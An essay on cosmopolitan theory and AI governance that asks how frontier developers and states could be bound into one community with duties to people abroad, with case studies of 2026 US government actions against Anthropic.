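# Binding AI developers and states into one community: moral, legal, political and economic forms

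## What a cosmopolitan community is and what would make it binding

Cosmopolitanism is the family of views on which all human beings are, or should be, members of a single community. Philosophers have mostly discussed what a citizen of one country owes to a stranger in another, and whether states should submit to a common law. Artificial intelligence adds another kind of party, the frontier developers, which are the few companies and laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their decisions affect people in countries where they have no office and pay no tax. The question is whether these developers and the world's states can belong to one community with obligations to all human beings and, if so, what would hold it together when a member would rather leave.

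### Who decides and who can compel

Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, describes how power is divided between AI developers and states. People inside private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. States have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and the firms themselves. A government can close its market to a model or cut off the chips for the next one, but it depends on developers for much of the technical knowledge it needs to govern them well.

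A state may have the power to bind AI developers but leave it unused or soon stop using it, as recent American policy shows. Export controls on advanced chips let Washington limit who can obtain the computing power needed to train frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the chip controls. By mid-2026 the same administration, worried about cybersecurity, had provided for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, including a classified benchmarking process.

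Maas writes that "we" must get AI governance right, and he uses the word more than 400 times in his book. Chesterman's best point is that a reason why humanity needs global governance of AI is not yet a reason for anyone in particular to create it. The "we" includes governments, international bodies and companies that hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end. Calling developers and states a "community" carries the same risk, because the word can suggest an agreement when nobody has yet agreed to do anything.

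Chesterman notes that in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, the member states of the United Nations committed themselves to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law, including human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Many states also remain outside most existing AI governance initiatives. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, and that a hundred other states were party to none.

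All this gives weight to an old complaint, reported in *Cosmopolitanism* (Held and Maffettone, 2017), that cosmopolitan plans for reform are too abstract to be credible and neglect the importance of power. A proposal for developers and states has to answer that complaint from the start by saying who holds which power and why they would use it for people elsewhere.

### What the members of a world community might share

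When someone asked Diogenes the Cynic, in the fourth century BCE, where he came from, he is said to have answered that he was a citizen of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), he was mainly refusing to agree that he owed special service to his native Sinope, and the historical record gives no clear sign that he took on a duty to everyone else instead. The Stoics added that goodness requires serving other human beings as best one can. They reasoned that because nobody can serve everyone equally well, a good person will at least consider moving abroad to be of use there.

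A company with customers in every country can easily meet Diogenes' standard by having no local loyalties, but that doesn't make it a member of any community. Rousseau complained of cosmopolitans who boast of loving everyone so that they may love no one.

Most present-day cosmopolitans have a moral community in mind. Its members accept duties to all human beings, and the sanctions are conscience, criticism and loss of trust. *Cosmopolitanism*, by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, sets out what the moral versions have in common. These versions treat human beings as the ultimate units of moral concern, and nations or states count only through the people in them. They include everyone and give each person's fate the same weight, no matter who that person is. The resulting demands hold for every agent, individual or collective. AI companies and states are collective agents, so the duties fall on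 them. Their own survival or prosperity, however, matters only so far as it matters to somebody.

Moral cosmopolitans disagree about how much room this leaves for loyalty. The strict view holds that people owe no more help to compatriots than to anyone else. The moderate view holds that they have a duty to human beings everywhere and also special duties to fellow citizens. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model can help an attacker shut down hospital networks, and it has a few days to warn people. A strict cosmopolitan wants the warning to go first to wherever it will prevent the most harm. That may still be the government of the home state (the state where the developer has its seat, and whose law reaches it first), if that government can protect the most people. A moderate can let the developer warn the home state first simply because it is the home state, provided that hospitals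 abroad get the warning in time to use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several arguments for special duties to fellow citizens and gives the strict cosmopolitan's replies. One argument is that people benefit from their fellow citizens and owe something in return. The strict cosmopolitan replies that the benefits come from the state, so citizens owe the state their cooperation, but it does not follow that they owe their neighbours more charity than they owe foreigners. The philosopher David Miller argues that citizenship, like friendship, would not be what it is without mutual obligations. The strict cosmopolitan asks for proof that citizenship really resembles friendship. A third argument, Kantian in origin, accepts the universal standard of justice and derives loyalty to one's own state from it. Justice requires just democratic states, and these work only if their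 citizens are specially committed to them, so anyone who wants justice everywhere must want that commitment too.

The Kantian position is the most useful of these for a designer because it justifies national loyalty on grounds that a foreigner could accept too. It also makes membership less demanding. It is hard to imagine an elected government promising to weigh its own voters' interests exactly as it weighs everyone else's. Under the moderate version, a government may put its citizens first as long as there are some things it will not do to people elsewhere or let its companies do to them.

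Political cosmopolitans want shared institutions in addition to shared duties. Members of a political community have common institutions whose decisions bind them all. Few cosmopolitans have gone as far as Anacharsis Cloots, who argued during the French Revolution for replacing all states with a single republic of individuals. He reasoned that if everyone gains by submitting to a state that provides security, the same argument supports a single state for the whole world. Others favour a federation with limited coercive power, or bodies with a narrow task such as war crimes or the environment. Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, proposes dispersing sovereignty vertically over many nested territorial units. Each unit is still a territory with a population. A frontier developer has neither, and it is not obvious at which level it would fit.

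Economic cosmopolitanism, in its pure form, is the ideal of one global market with little political involvement. Dietrich Hermann Hegewisch, who developed the idea around 1800, expected national governments to become almost negligible as trade grew freer. Critics object that large multinationals can impose demands that weak states cannot reasonably refuse, and that the population has no effective democratic control over the result. Developers and governments form an economic community if shared markets, supplies, ownership or returns hold them together. This does not require Hegewisch's programme, and strong states can take part.

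Another form, cultural cosmopolitanism, values the mixing of cultures and rejects exclusive attachment to any one of them. It imposes no particular duty on companies and gives states no means of enforcing one, so a designer of institutions can set it aside.

Legal cosmopolitanism should be treated as a separate form, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not classify it as one. As Pogge's chapter defines it, legal cosmopolitanism demands a particular institutional order, a universal polity open to all human beings, while the moral kinds supply a standard for judging any institutional order. Whether that standard favours a world state, a federation or the present system of states is an open and partly empirical question. Duties to humanity do not require a world government, and Mikalsen (2019) likewise sees no necessary conflict between moral cosmopolitanism and an international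 legal order of sovereign states, in which all states are legal equals and each may organise its own institutions.

A legal community can require much less than Pogge's universal polity. It exists wherever a court, tribunal or regulator can apply common rules to the members. It also differs from a political community, because a party can be subject to a rule without any share in making it. The International Criminal Court, for example, can hold individuals responsible for crimes under international law, but states set it up and individuals have no vote in it. A developer could likewise be subject to rules it had no share in making, or it could have a seat in a body whose decisions no court will enforce. A designer who treats legal community as a form of political community may not notice which of these arrangements is being offered.

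### Kant's league and the problem of force

Kant's plan for peace among states, *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is the classic attempt to bind parties that have no superior. It begins from the state of nature, in which parties have no common law or enforcer above them. States are in that condition, so each judges its own case, they settle disputes by war rather than in court, and a peace treaty ends one war but leaves the next one possible.

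Kant proposed a league of states that aims to end all wars. The league would secure each state's freedom but have no power to impose common laws on its members or enforce them, as a state does with individuals. He expected it to grow by attraction, as other states joined a powerful and enlightened people that had made itself a republic. He also sketched a cosmopolitan law that gives individuals some rights against states other than their own. He wrote little about the league's daily business, but Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, points to a passage in a later work in which Kant models it on a congress where delegates bring complaints and submit conflicts to mediation and arbitration.

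Critics from Johann Gottlieb Fichte in 1796 to Jürgen Habermas in recent decades have found this inconsistent. Kant holds that individuals must leave the state of nature by accepting common laws and an authority that can enforce them because, even if nobody is wicked, the possibility that one person will violate another's freedom leaves everyone's rights insecure. The critics reply that if this argument is sound for individuals, it is also sound for states, and only a federation with coercive powers can end the state of nature among them. Kant almost concedes the point. He writes that reason demands a world republic, that states do not want one, and that the league is its "negative surrogate". He seems to be weakening a requirement to suit those who are supposed to meet it, which he condemns elsewhere.

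Friedrich Gentz, another early critic, objected on more practical grounds that states will join and stay in a voluntary league only while they are interested in peace. They will leave when they see their interests differently, he argued, so they were never really committed and the league makes no difference.

Kleingeld defends Kant by denying that individuals and states are in the same position. Before individuals form a state they have no rule of law, so even a flawed state improves on what they had. A state already has law inside it. Forcing it into a federation would override the autonomy of its citizens, who are meant to make their laws together, even if they live under a despot. Such a people may want to be rid of its ruler without wanting the particular federation its liberators have in mind. Kleingeld compares the case to a state that dissolves an abusive marriage and then assigns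 the victim a new spouse of good character. One modern author takes the opposite view and suggests that the great powers could agree on a world state and compel everybody else to join, an arrangement whose structure Kleingeld finds plainly despotic. On her reading, the league is a first step, and the goal remains a coercive federation that peoples join freely.

This defends Kant's consistency better than it answers Gentz. Kleingeld replies to Gentz that the critics would now have to show that channels for communication and negotiation do nothing for peace. They very likely cannot show that, but a league can help and still fail to bind a member when it matters. The history of human rights is somewhat encouraging. Chesterman recounts that states deliberately began with commitments that had wide participation but shallow obligations. The process took much of a century, though, and he doubts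 that AI leaves as much time.

Kant exempts states from compulsion because a state is a union of people who give themselves laws. A company is not such a union. Its shareholders and staff are citizens of states, not of the company, and it is already subject to a state's coercive law without anyone thinking this violates its autonomy. The argument that protects a people from a federation it has not chosen therefore does not protect a developer. The obstacle to binding developers lies with the states. A developer's home state may decline to use its power, and other states have only the leverage that their markets, supplies and infrastructure give them. Gentz's worry still applies in full to the home state itself.

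There are more options between Kant's league and Fichte's federation than either of them explored. An obligation is binding when others can penalize a member for dropping it, and military force is only one way to do so. Others can also refuse to trade, withhold chips or cloud services, cancel a licence, or stop sharing information about attacks. Criticism is a penalty too if the member depends on its reputation. The penalties must outweigh what a member expects to gain by leaving or cheating, so a duty to publish a safety report will need very different penalties from a duty to give up a profitable model. A community with too little enforcement amounts to Gentz's league, but the states that hold the power may never sign up to one with too much.

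### Four questions to put to any arrangement

Anyone designing or judging a community of developers and states can start with four questions: who is a member, what do members owe and to whom, who decides, and what happens after a breach? A small invented example shows how to apply them.

Suppose a country's structural engineers form a professional association with one rule. A member who finds that a building is unsafe must warn the people inside, even if the client paying for the inspection forbids it.

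An engineers' association admits individual engineers, but not the construction firms that employ most of them. Its members owe a duty to the people in the buildings, who are also outside the association, so none of the members are among those the duty benefits. That is not a problem in itself. By contrast, an association whose only rule forbids members to undercut each other's fees imposes duties and may have harsh penalties, but its members owe nothing to anyone outside. It can be fully binding and still be a cartel. A community is cosmopolitan only if its members' duties extend to people outside it, and ultimately to all of them.

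Suppose the engineers elect a council, the council writes the code, and a panel of engineers hears complaints. An engineer then keeps quiet about a cracked column, and a tenant finds out. If only members may bring a complaint, the tenant has to find an engineer who is willing to accuse a colleague. The tenant lacks standing, the right to take part in an institution in one's own name, for instance by voting or suing. Under the code, the engineer rightly owes this duty to the tenant, but the tenant cannot enforce it alone. The panel also has a trace of Kant's problem, because the profession judges its own case.

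The panel finds that the engineer breached the code and expels her. In a country where anyone may practise, she loses a credential and maybe a few clients. If a statute lets only members sign structural drawings, the same decision ends her career. If there is no such statute but insurers refuse to cover buildings that a non-member has inspected, she can legally keep working but will find hardly any work. The code and the panel are identical in all three countries, so the code alone does not show how binding it is. That depends on bodies outside the association, the legislature in the second country and insurers in the third.

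Read together, the answers also reveal a gap. The construction firm that employed the engineer controls her salary and the schedule, decided to keep the building open, and may have told her to keep quiet about the column. But the firm never joined the association, so it owes the tenants nothing under the code, and the association can punish only the engineer, even if she was following the firm's orders.

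## Deciding whether companies are members or only subject to the rules

The construction firm in the engineers' example owed the tenants nothing because it had never joined the association. Firms could be made to join, but a cosmopolitan community consists of human beings of equal worth, and a company is neither a human being nor a state. Its staff, shareholders and customers already belong as people. If companies counted too, someone with shares in ten AI developers would in effect count eleven times as much as a farmer with no shares.

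According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant regarded all rational beings as members of one moral community, in which, like citizens, they are free, equal and independent and live under their own common laws, the laws of morality. A company, like any collective agent, can share the community's duties even though the community does not exist for its sake. Whether it should also have a say in the rules is a separate question.

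### Kant's law between states and strangers

Kant divided public law into three spheres. The law of a state governs the people within it, and the law of nations governs relations between states. To these he added cosmopolitan law, which governs relations between states and foreigners. It regards both as citizens of a universal state of humankind, and gives rights to individuals as well as states. A state that mistreats a foreign traveller therefore wrongs the traveller directly, even if the traveller's government does not object.

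In *Perpetual Peace* Kant limits this law to hospitality. A stranger who arrives peacefully may present himself and propose trade or other contact, and the hosts may not treat him as an enemy. They may turn him away unless this would cause his death. He has no right to stay as a guest without a special agreement. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant adds that newcomers need a contract to settle on land that others use, and that the contract must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance.

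Kant had the European trading companies in mind. He complained that the commercial states of Europe treated visiting a country as conquering it. In India they had brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, war, famine and rebellion followed. He thought China and Japan were wise to restrict such visitors. He also noted, with some satisfaction, that the violence was unprofitable and the trading companies were close to collapse.

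Under Kant's rule, an AI developer could offer its model in any country, and any country could refuse it. An agreement that a government signed without understanding what the model can do would carry little weight. The rule would not help a hospital abroad that wants the model but cannot get it, because hospitality protects the attempt to make contact and gives nobody a right to be supplied. Kant also does not work out whether a trading company should answer for itself or through the state that chartered it. Anyone designing rules for AI developers has to decide this, and there are four main options: the home state can answer for the developer, the developer can have duties of its own, it can have a seat or vote, or the rules can apply to the people who work there.

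### Letting the home state answer

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the clearest model for the home state's role. During the negotiations the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States wanted to allow private companies in. Article VI allows companies to operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities there, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise what its companies do. A similar article for AI would make the United States answerable to other states for what American developers release, and the developers would not be parties to the treaty.

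One advantage of this arrangement is that a foreign government with a complaint knows whom to address, and the home state cannot excuse itself by saying that a private firm did the damage. Another is that it relies on powers states already have, such as licensing, inspection and fines. Verity Harding, whose book is one of three reviewed in Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), takes the treaty as a precedent for AI. Chesterman finds this a curious choice because private interests now drive space exploration, and Elon Musk dominates the American space programme while also being a leading figure in AI. A government that needs a company's rockets will hesitate to withdraw that company's licence.

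The same could happen with AI if the home state depends on a developer, wants a national champion or has its own plans for the model. An outsider could recognise this failure if foreign complaints accumulate but the home state never refuses a licence or attaches an unwelcome condition. The home state can also be too strict and cut off people abroad for reasons that have little to do with their safety. In both cases, the people affected have no claim under Article VI unless their own governments choose to complain, because the article makes states responsible only to other states.

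### Giving the company duties of its own

In *Agents of Justice* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the main argument for addressing companies directly. She notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants rights to everyone but leaves the task of securing them mainly to states. That works only if states are willing and able to do it, and many are neither.

O'Neill distinguishes primary agents of justice, which decide how to put principles of justice into practice within a domain and can assign tasks to others, from secondary agents, which contribute mainly by obeying the primary agents' rules. States are usually primary agents and companies secondary ones. This division fails in a weak state, where a mining company may have no labour inspectorate to obey. O'Neill therefore asks what each agent can do, given its resources and situation. Some companies can pay decent wages,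 refuse bribes and keep their waste out of rivers even where no official would make them. She rejects the claim that companies cannot do this because they exist only to make profits. That view comes from economic theory, and real companies vary. She also recognises that a company can use the same power to make a weak state worse.

Her argument applies well to AI developers. Suppose a gang uses a model to defraud pensioners in a country whose police have no specialists in computer crime. The developer can see the pattern in its logs, close the accounts and warn the banks. If its only duty were to obey local law, it would do nothing wrong by ignoring the fraud.

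The reply is that this hands public authority to bodies that nobody elected. The developer would decide which frauds to pursue, how much private correspondence to read and whose accounts to close on suspicion. The people affected cannot vote it out, and it may leave when the market shrinks. The government also has less reason to train its own police. In 1765, for example, the East India Company acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which gave a trading firm one of the main powers of a government without making it accountable to the population.

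I think the reply answers only part of O'Neill's case. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond has carried out a duty without gaining any authority over the pond. A developer that refuses to help a fraudster, or tells a bank that it is under attack, is in much the same position. A developer that decides how a whole population must trade privacy against security is in a different one, because reasonable people disagree about that and have institutions, however weak, for settling it. So a company can have duties to refrain, to warn and to rescue without anyone's vote. But it needs a mandate to make decisions that distribute burdens among other people, and it should stop making them once a competent public body takes over.

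A company that interprets its own duties tends to interpret them in ways that suit it. One sign of this is a safety policy that changes just before a launch it would have prevented. Chesterman gives the larger example of OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 as a non-profit to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As training costs rose, it adopted a structure that allowed investors a capped profit. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and the board was replaced.

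### Whether power should earn a seat

Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. The machine-learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Governments that try to apply existing antitrust and intellectual property law have found their lawyers outmatched. Chesterman compares technology companies with the East India Company of the early nineteenth century, which by his account controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Today's companies have less economic and military power, he writes, but arguably more cultural and political influence.

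The comparison also shows that AI developers lack the force of states, though they rival them in technical knowledge and in their reach into people's lives. A state that is ready to accept the consequences can still overrule them. Parliament ended the East India Company's rule in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, by transferring its territories and armies to the Crown and replacing its directors with a minister answerable to Parliament. Chesterman thinks that states could one day nationalise AI developers in a similar way, though in January 2026 he saw no appetite for a confrontation. China has already shown that a determined state can break up its technology companies. Between 2020 and 2023, its campaign against them wiped trillions of dollars off their share value, and Alibaba was split into six entities.

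This knowledge is the best reason for giving developers a say in the rules. Rules written without them may be impossible to follow or easy to evade, and a company that helped to write a rule will find it harder to call it unworkable. Yet Chesterman says that international organisations such as the United Nations often vehemently oppose the direct participation of private companies. In its first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, the General Assembly addressed member states "and, where applicable, other stakeholders", and only encouraged the private sector to obey the applicable law.

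There are good reasons to resist giving developers a vote. Chesterman writes that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but lack the leverage to do it, while the companies that have the leverage have no interest in restraints that reduce their profits. A vote would add formal power to that leverage. The International Labour Organization lets employers vote, but workers' delegates vote too. A body in which only developers and governments voted would have no counterpart to those delegates. One sign that it had gone wrong would be if every requirement it set were one that the largest developers already met and newcomers could not afford to meet.

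A developer can have a seat without a vote, however. It could have the right to see a draft rule, give evidence, answer a complaint and challenge a decision before an independent tribunal. These forms of standing give rule-makers most of the knowledge they need and give the developer some protection against arbitrary treatment, without letting it decide what it owes to others.

### Reaching the people who work there

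A purist who counts only human beings as members could leave the company out and address its staff. Its researchers, engineers and executives are already full members of the community, and they know what the model can do before anyone else does. A professional code could require them to report a dangerous finding or refuse certain work. A home state could back the code with licences, just as one country lets only members of its engineers' association sign structural drawings.

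Often no single person makes a company's decisions. One team trains the model, another tests it, and a third sets the release date without having read the test results closely. Each person may have behaved decently. An employee who objects can be replaced, and a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job has more to lose than a colleague who is a citizen. If employees resign in protest one after another and the releases go ahead unchanged, the duties fall on people who cannot carry them out.

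Collective action by workers helps, but it is uncommon and can serve any cause. Chesterman cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought to limit AI to assisting writers, as an exception in the United States, where workers seldom exercise such power. In the same year, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, using their power against the board that was supposed to protect humanity's interests.

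### Two disputes with a home state

In 2026 the American government twice overrode the developer Anthropic, and the two disputes can help test these arrangements. In the first, Harris and Cho (2026) report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company had asked the Department of Defense to exclude two uses of its Claude models, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

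Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the ban on contractors, ruling that they violated the company's constitutional rights and administrative law. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its own supply chain. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court required only that the government's judgement be reasonable and did not require hostile intent. The evidence included Anthropic's objection to a potential operation as a breach of its terms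 of use. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case and the government was opposing the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

A developer that acts on its own duties can thus give its home state a lawful reason to exclude it. Anthropic could at least take its case to court, which a company whose state answers for it might not be able to do. The duties were also partly national, since the surveillance exception, as Anthropic worded it, covered only Americans. A cosmopolitan would ask why it didn't cover other people too.

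In the second dispute, people abroad lost access to Anthropic's models. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling the models for all customers, because it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice.

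Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required a licence for any export of the models or any transfer to a foreign person. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence if goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

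Both were weak grounds for a worldwide ban. In its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

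The government's reasons are also disputed. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter raised the fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Bloomberg reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by Business Standard). Both reports could be right if the letter named a risk without giving evidence for it, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that it had received no specific details. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but maintained that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

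On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos controls, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI did so, but objected to such a process as a long-term default.

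If the home state is responsible for the developer, the United States acted within its role when it saw a danger and supervised its company. But its order restricted access by nationality. A vetted foreign engineer at Anthropic lost access, while an unvetted American customer kept it. Even a moderate cosmopolitan, who lets a government put its citizens first, can ask for the restriction to match the risk more closely. The governments of the excluded users had no forum in which to ask for this.

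Anthropic's own duties gave it grounds to object but no means of resisting, since Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Placing the duties on its staff would have helped even less, because some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards were foreign nationals whom the order barred from the model. Anthropic did have an informal say, as its technical staff met officials almost daily, and a solution emerged in 18 days. A customer with employees in Canada had to file a lawsuit to be heard.

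Anthropic, the developer in this case, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a process would make a company subject to the rules and give it standing to contest how they are applied, which is the most defensible status for a developer. The developer should have no vote, but it should have its own duties to refrain, warn and rescue. Its home state should answer to other states for supervising it, and the law should protect staff who report a danger.

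The people who use the service must have the same standing. An emergency order may have to take effect before anyone can be heard, but within days the home state should have to show an independent body what the danger is and why the restriction fits it. Both the company and the Canadian employees should be able to appear before that body.

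## Agreeing on shared moral duties

A moral community's only sanctions are conscience, criticism and loss of trust, so its members have to find the reasons for their duties convincing. A company in San Francisco, a regulator in Brussels and a ministry in Beijing do not share a philosophy, so a duty is more likely to last if they can justify it from different premises.

Kant's premise is that one must treat every person as an end, someone with purposes of their own, and never merely as a means to other people's purposes. The utilitarian premise is that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, applied it across borders and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appealed to the "common and equal utility of all nations". Both premises imply that developers and states should not impose grave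 risks on people abroad who have no say, and should warn them of danger and help to repair harm. The premises differ on some details that matter to anyone designing the community.

### What developers and states owe people abroad

Suppose a developer wants to release a model a month early. Its tests suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance that criminals will use the model in that month to shut down a foreign power grid, which would kill 10,000 people. A utilitarian multiplies the two numbers to get ten expected deaths, counts them the same as ten deaths at home, and concludes that a month's extra revenue does not outweigh them. A Kantian asks whether the people who depend on the grid could agree to the gamble. They have no reason to agree, because they would bear the danger while the developer kept the money.

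The risks an AI developer imposes are less reciprocal than the ordinary risks everyone imposes on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day, and a rule against all risk would keep everybody at home. But most people can take part in driving and benefit from it, under traffic laws that their own legislature wrote. A pensioner in Nairobi cannot expose the developer to a comparable risk and has no part in making the rules it operates under.

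The premises lead to different conclusions when the early release would also do great good, for instance by speeding up a medicine that saves 100,000 lives. A utilitarian may then approve of the release. Anthropic's chief executive gives some weight to this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and counts the loss of such benefits as a drawback of not building it. A Kantian cannot so easily weigh one person's cure against another's death, and wants the people at risk to have a say before the release. The home state is in the same position as the developer. If it could stop the release but allows it, it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its own voters gained.

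The duty to warn is easier to agree on. The Kantian objects that a developer that hides a danger denies people the chance to decide how to respond to it. The utilitarian adds that a warning takes little effort and may let a hospital disconnect its machines in time. Both can accept a delay that is meant to protect the people in danger, but not one meant to protect the company's next share sale. For example, if a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, an immediate announcement would also help attackers, so the developer should tell the software's maker first and the public once a fix is available.

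Governments have broken this duty, and other people have been harmed as a result. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw then leaked, and in 2017 attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A government that tests AI models before release will learn of many more such flaws and will be tempted to keep them secret too.

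An AI company's employees are usually the first to know about the risks its systems pose. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier developers described risks ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control of AI systems, and asked the companies not to retaliate against people who raise such concerns in public. A company's acceptance of a duty to warn means little if it can dismiss the employees who would give the warnings.

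Kantians and utilitarians agree that whoever causes harm should ordinarily repair it, but they disagree about who should pay if the culprit cannot. For a Kantian, whoever wrongs a person owes that person restitution, and a gift to somebody else does not settle the debt. A utilitarian wants help to come from whoever can give it most cheaply, but also wants culprits to pay because that makes others more careful. If a small developer's model destroys a foreign hospital's records and the developer goes bankrupt, the utilitarian turns to richer developers and to states. The Kantian can ask them too, but only under a general duty to help people in need, which leaves each giver considerable freedom to decide whom to help and how much. A fund that developers pay into in advance would compensate the hospital under either view.

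### How far a government may favour its own citizens

A government might have fifty specialists who can work out how an AI model could attack power grids. They have time to protect either the national grid or the older grids of several poorer countries, where the same work would prevent about twice as many deaths. A strict cosmopolitan would send them abroad. A moderate cosmopolitan may keep them at home, because a special duty to fellow citizens can sometimes outweigh the greater benefit abroad, but not always. If the work abroad would prevent a hundred times as many deaths, a moderate who still kept all fifty at home would be giving little weight to the duty to humanity.

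In practice the two views are often closer than this, since even a strict cosmopolitan can put fellow citizens first when that does the most good. National specialists know their own grid and its engineers, and if every government protected its own grid well, nobody would need help from abroad. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that duties to compatriots are a share of everyone's general duties that the system of states assigns to each government. On his account, when a state cannot protect its people, the duty to do so falls to everyone else.

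There is no such disagreement about shifting danger onto foreigners. Suppose the government lets a developer try out a half-tested model on foreign users for three months before allowing it at home. This makes its citizens safer by putting foreigners at risk. Parents may buy a bicycle helmet for their own child and not for the neighbour's, but they may not pump the water from their flooded cellar into the neighbour's. A special duty gives a government a reason to help its citizens more, but it does not reduce what the government owes to everyone else. Goodin even points out that states must in some ways treat foreigners better than citizens, since a state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners.

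Some critics doubt that people can be loyal to humanity. They argue that people need a stronger attachment to their own nation, and that weakening it would damage their ability to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is true of everyone, because human psychology has proved quite malleable, and cosmopolitans only have to show that some people manage without such an attachment. Some cosmopolitans add that loyalty grows as people mature, from those who raised them to their country and eventually to humanity. The encyclopedia notes that this claim needs evidence as much as the critics' does.

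A better version of the objection takes up the Kantian point that democracies need specially committed citizens. The cosmopolitan can answer that citizens can have this commitment to a constitution and its institutions without thinking that their compatriots deserve more than other people.

Either way, the duties not to endanger, to warn and to repair require very little loyalty. An airline can maintain its engines without feeling any attachment to the people under its flight path. The objection is stronger when a duty becomes expensive, because voters who feel nothing for strangers may remove a government that spends heavily on them. In that case, the moderate version is the most that an elected government can promise and deliver.

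### Whether shared danger creates duties

All the duties so far rest on equal human worth, which some people see as a Western doctrine. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, reports the criticism that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that cultures which put the community first may not find individual rights so important. Privacy, for instance, matters more in some cultures than in others. Appeals to dignity may not settle much either, since people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Coeckelbergh is sympathetic to a pluralism in which cultures look for common ground through dialogue and leave room for different interpretations.

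The three duties hold up fairly well against this criticism because they require so little agreement. A culture that cares mainly about the community has as much reason as any other to object when an attack cuts off the community's water. But the criticism does apply to how a developer carries out its duties. A developer that decides alone what counts as a grave risk to people in Indonesia treats them as passive recipients of its care, as critics have long accused well-off cosmopolitans of doing.

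The sociologist Ulrich Beck looked for a basis for community that does not depend on a shared philosophy. Beck, Blok and colleagues (2013), in *Cosmopolitan communities of climate risk*, propose that people who face the same global danger may begin to imagine themselves as one community, and ask where this is already happening. Blok and Tschötschel (2016), in *World port cities as cosmopolitan risk community*, trace one such community among port cities in Europe and East Asia. A common picture of the risks and opportunities of climate change connects these cities, and it circulates through networks of local governments, international organisations, multinational insurers and campaign groups. Hospitals and banks that depend on the same software, and fear the same AI-assisted attacks on it, could form a similar community.

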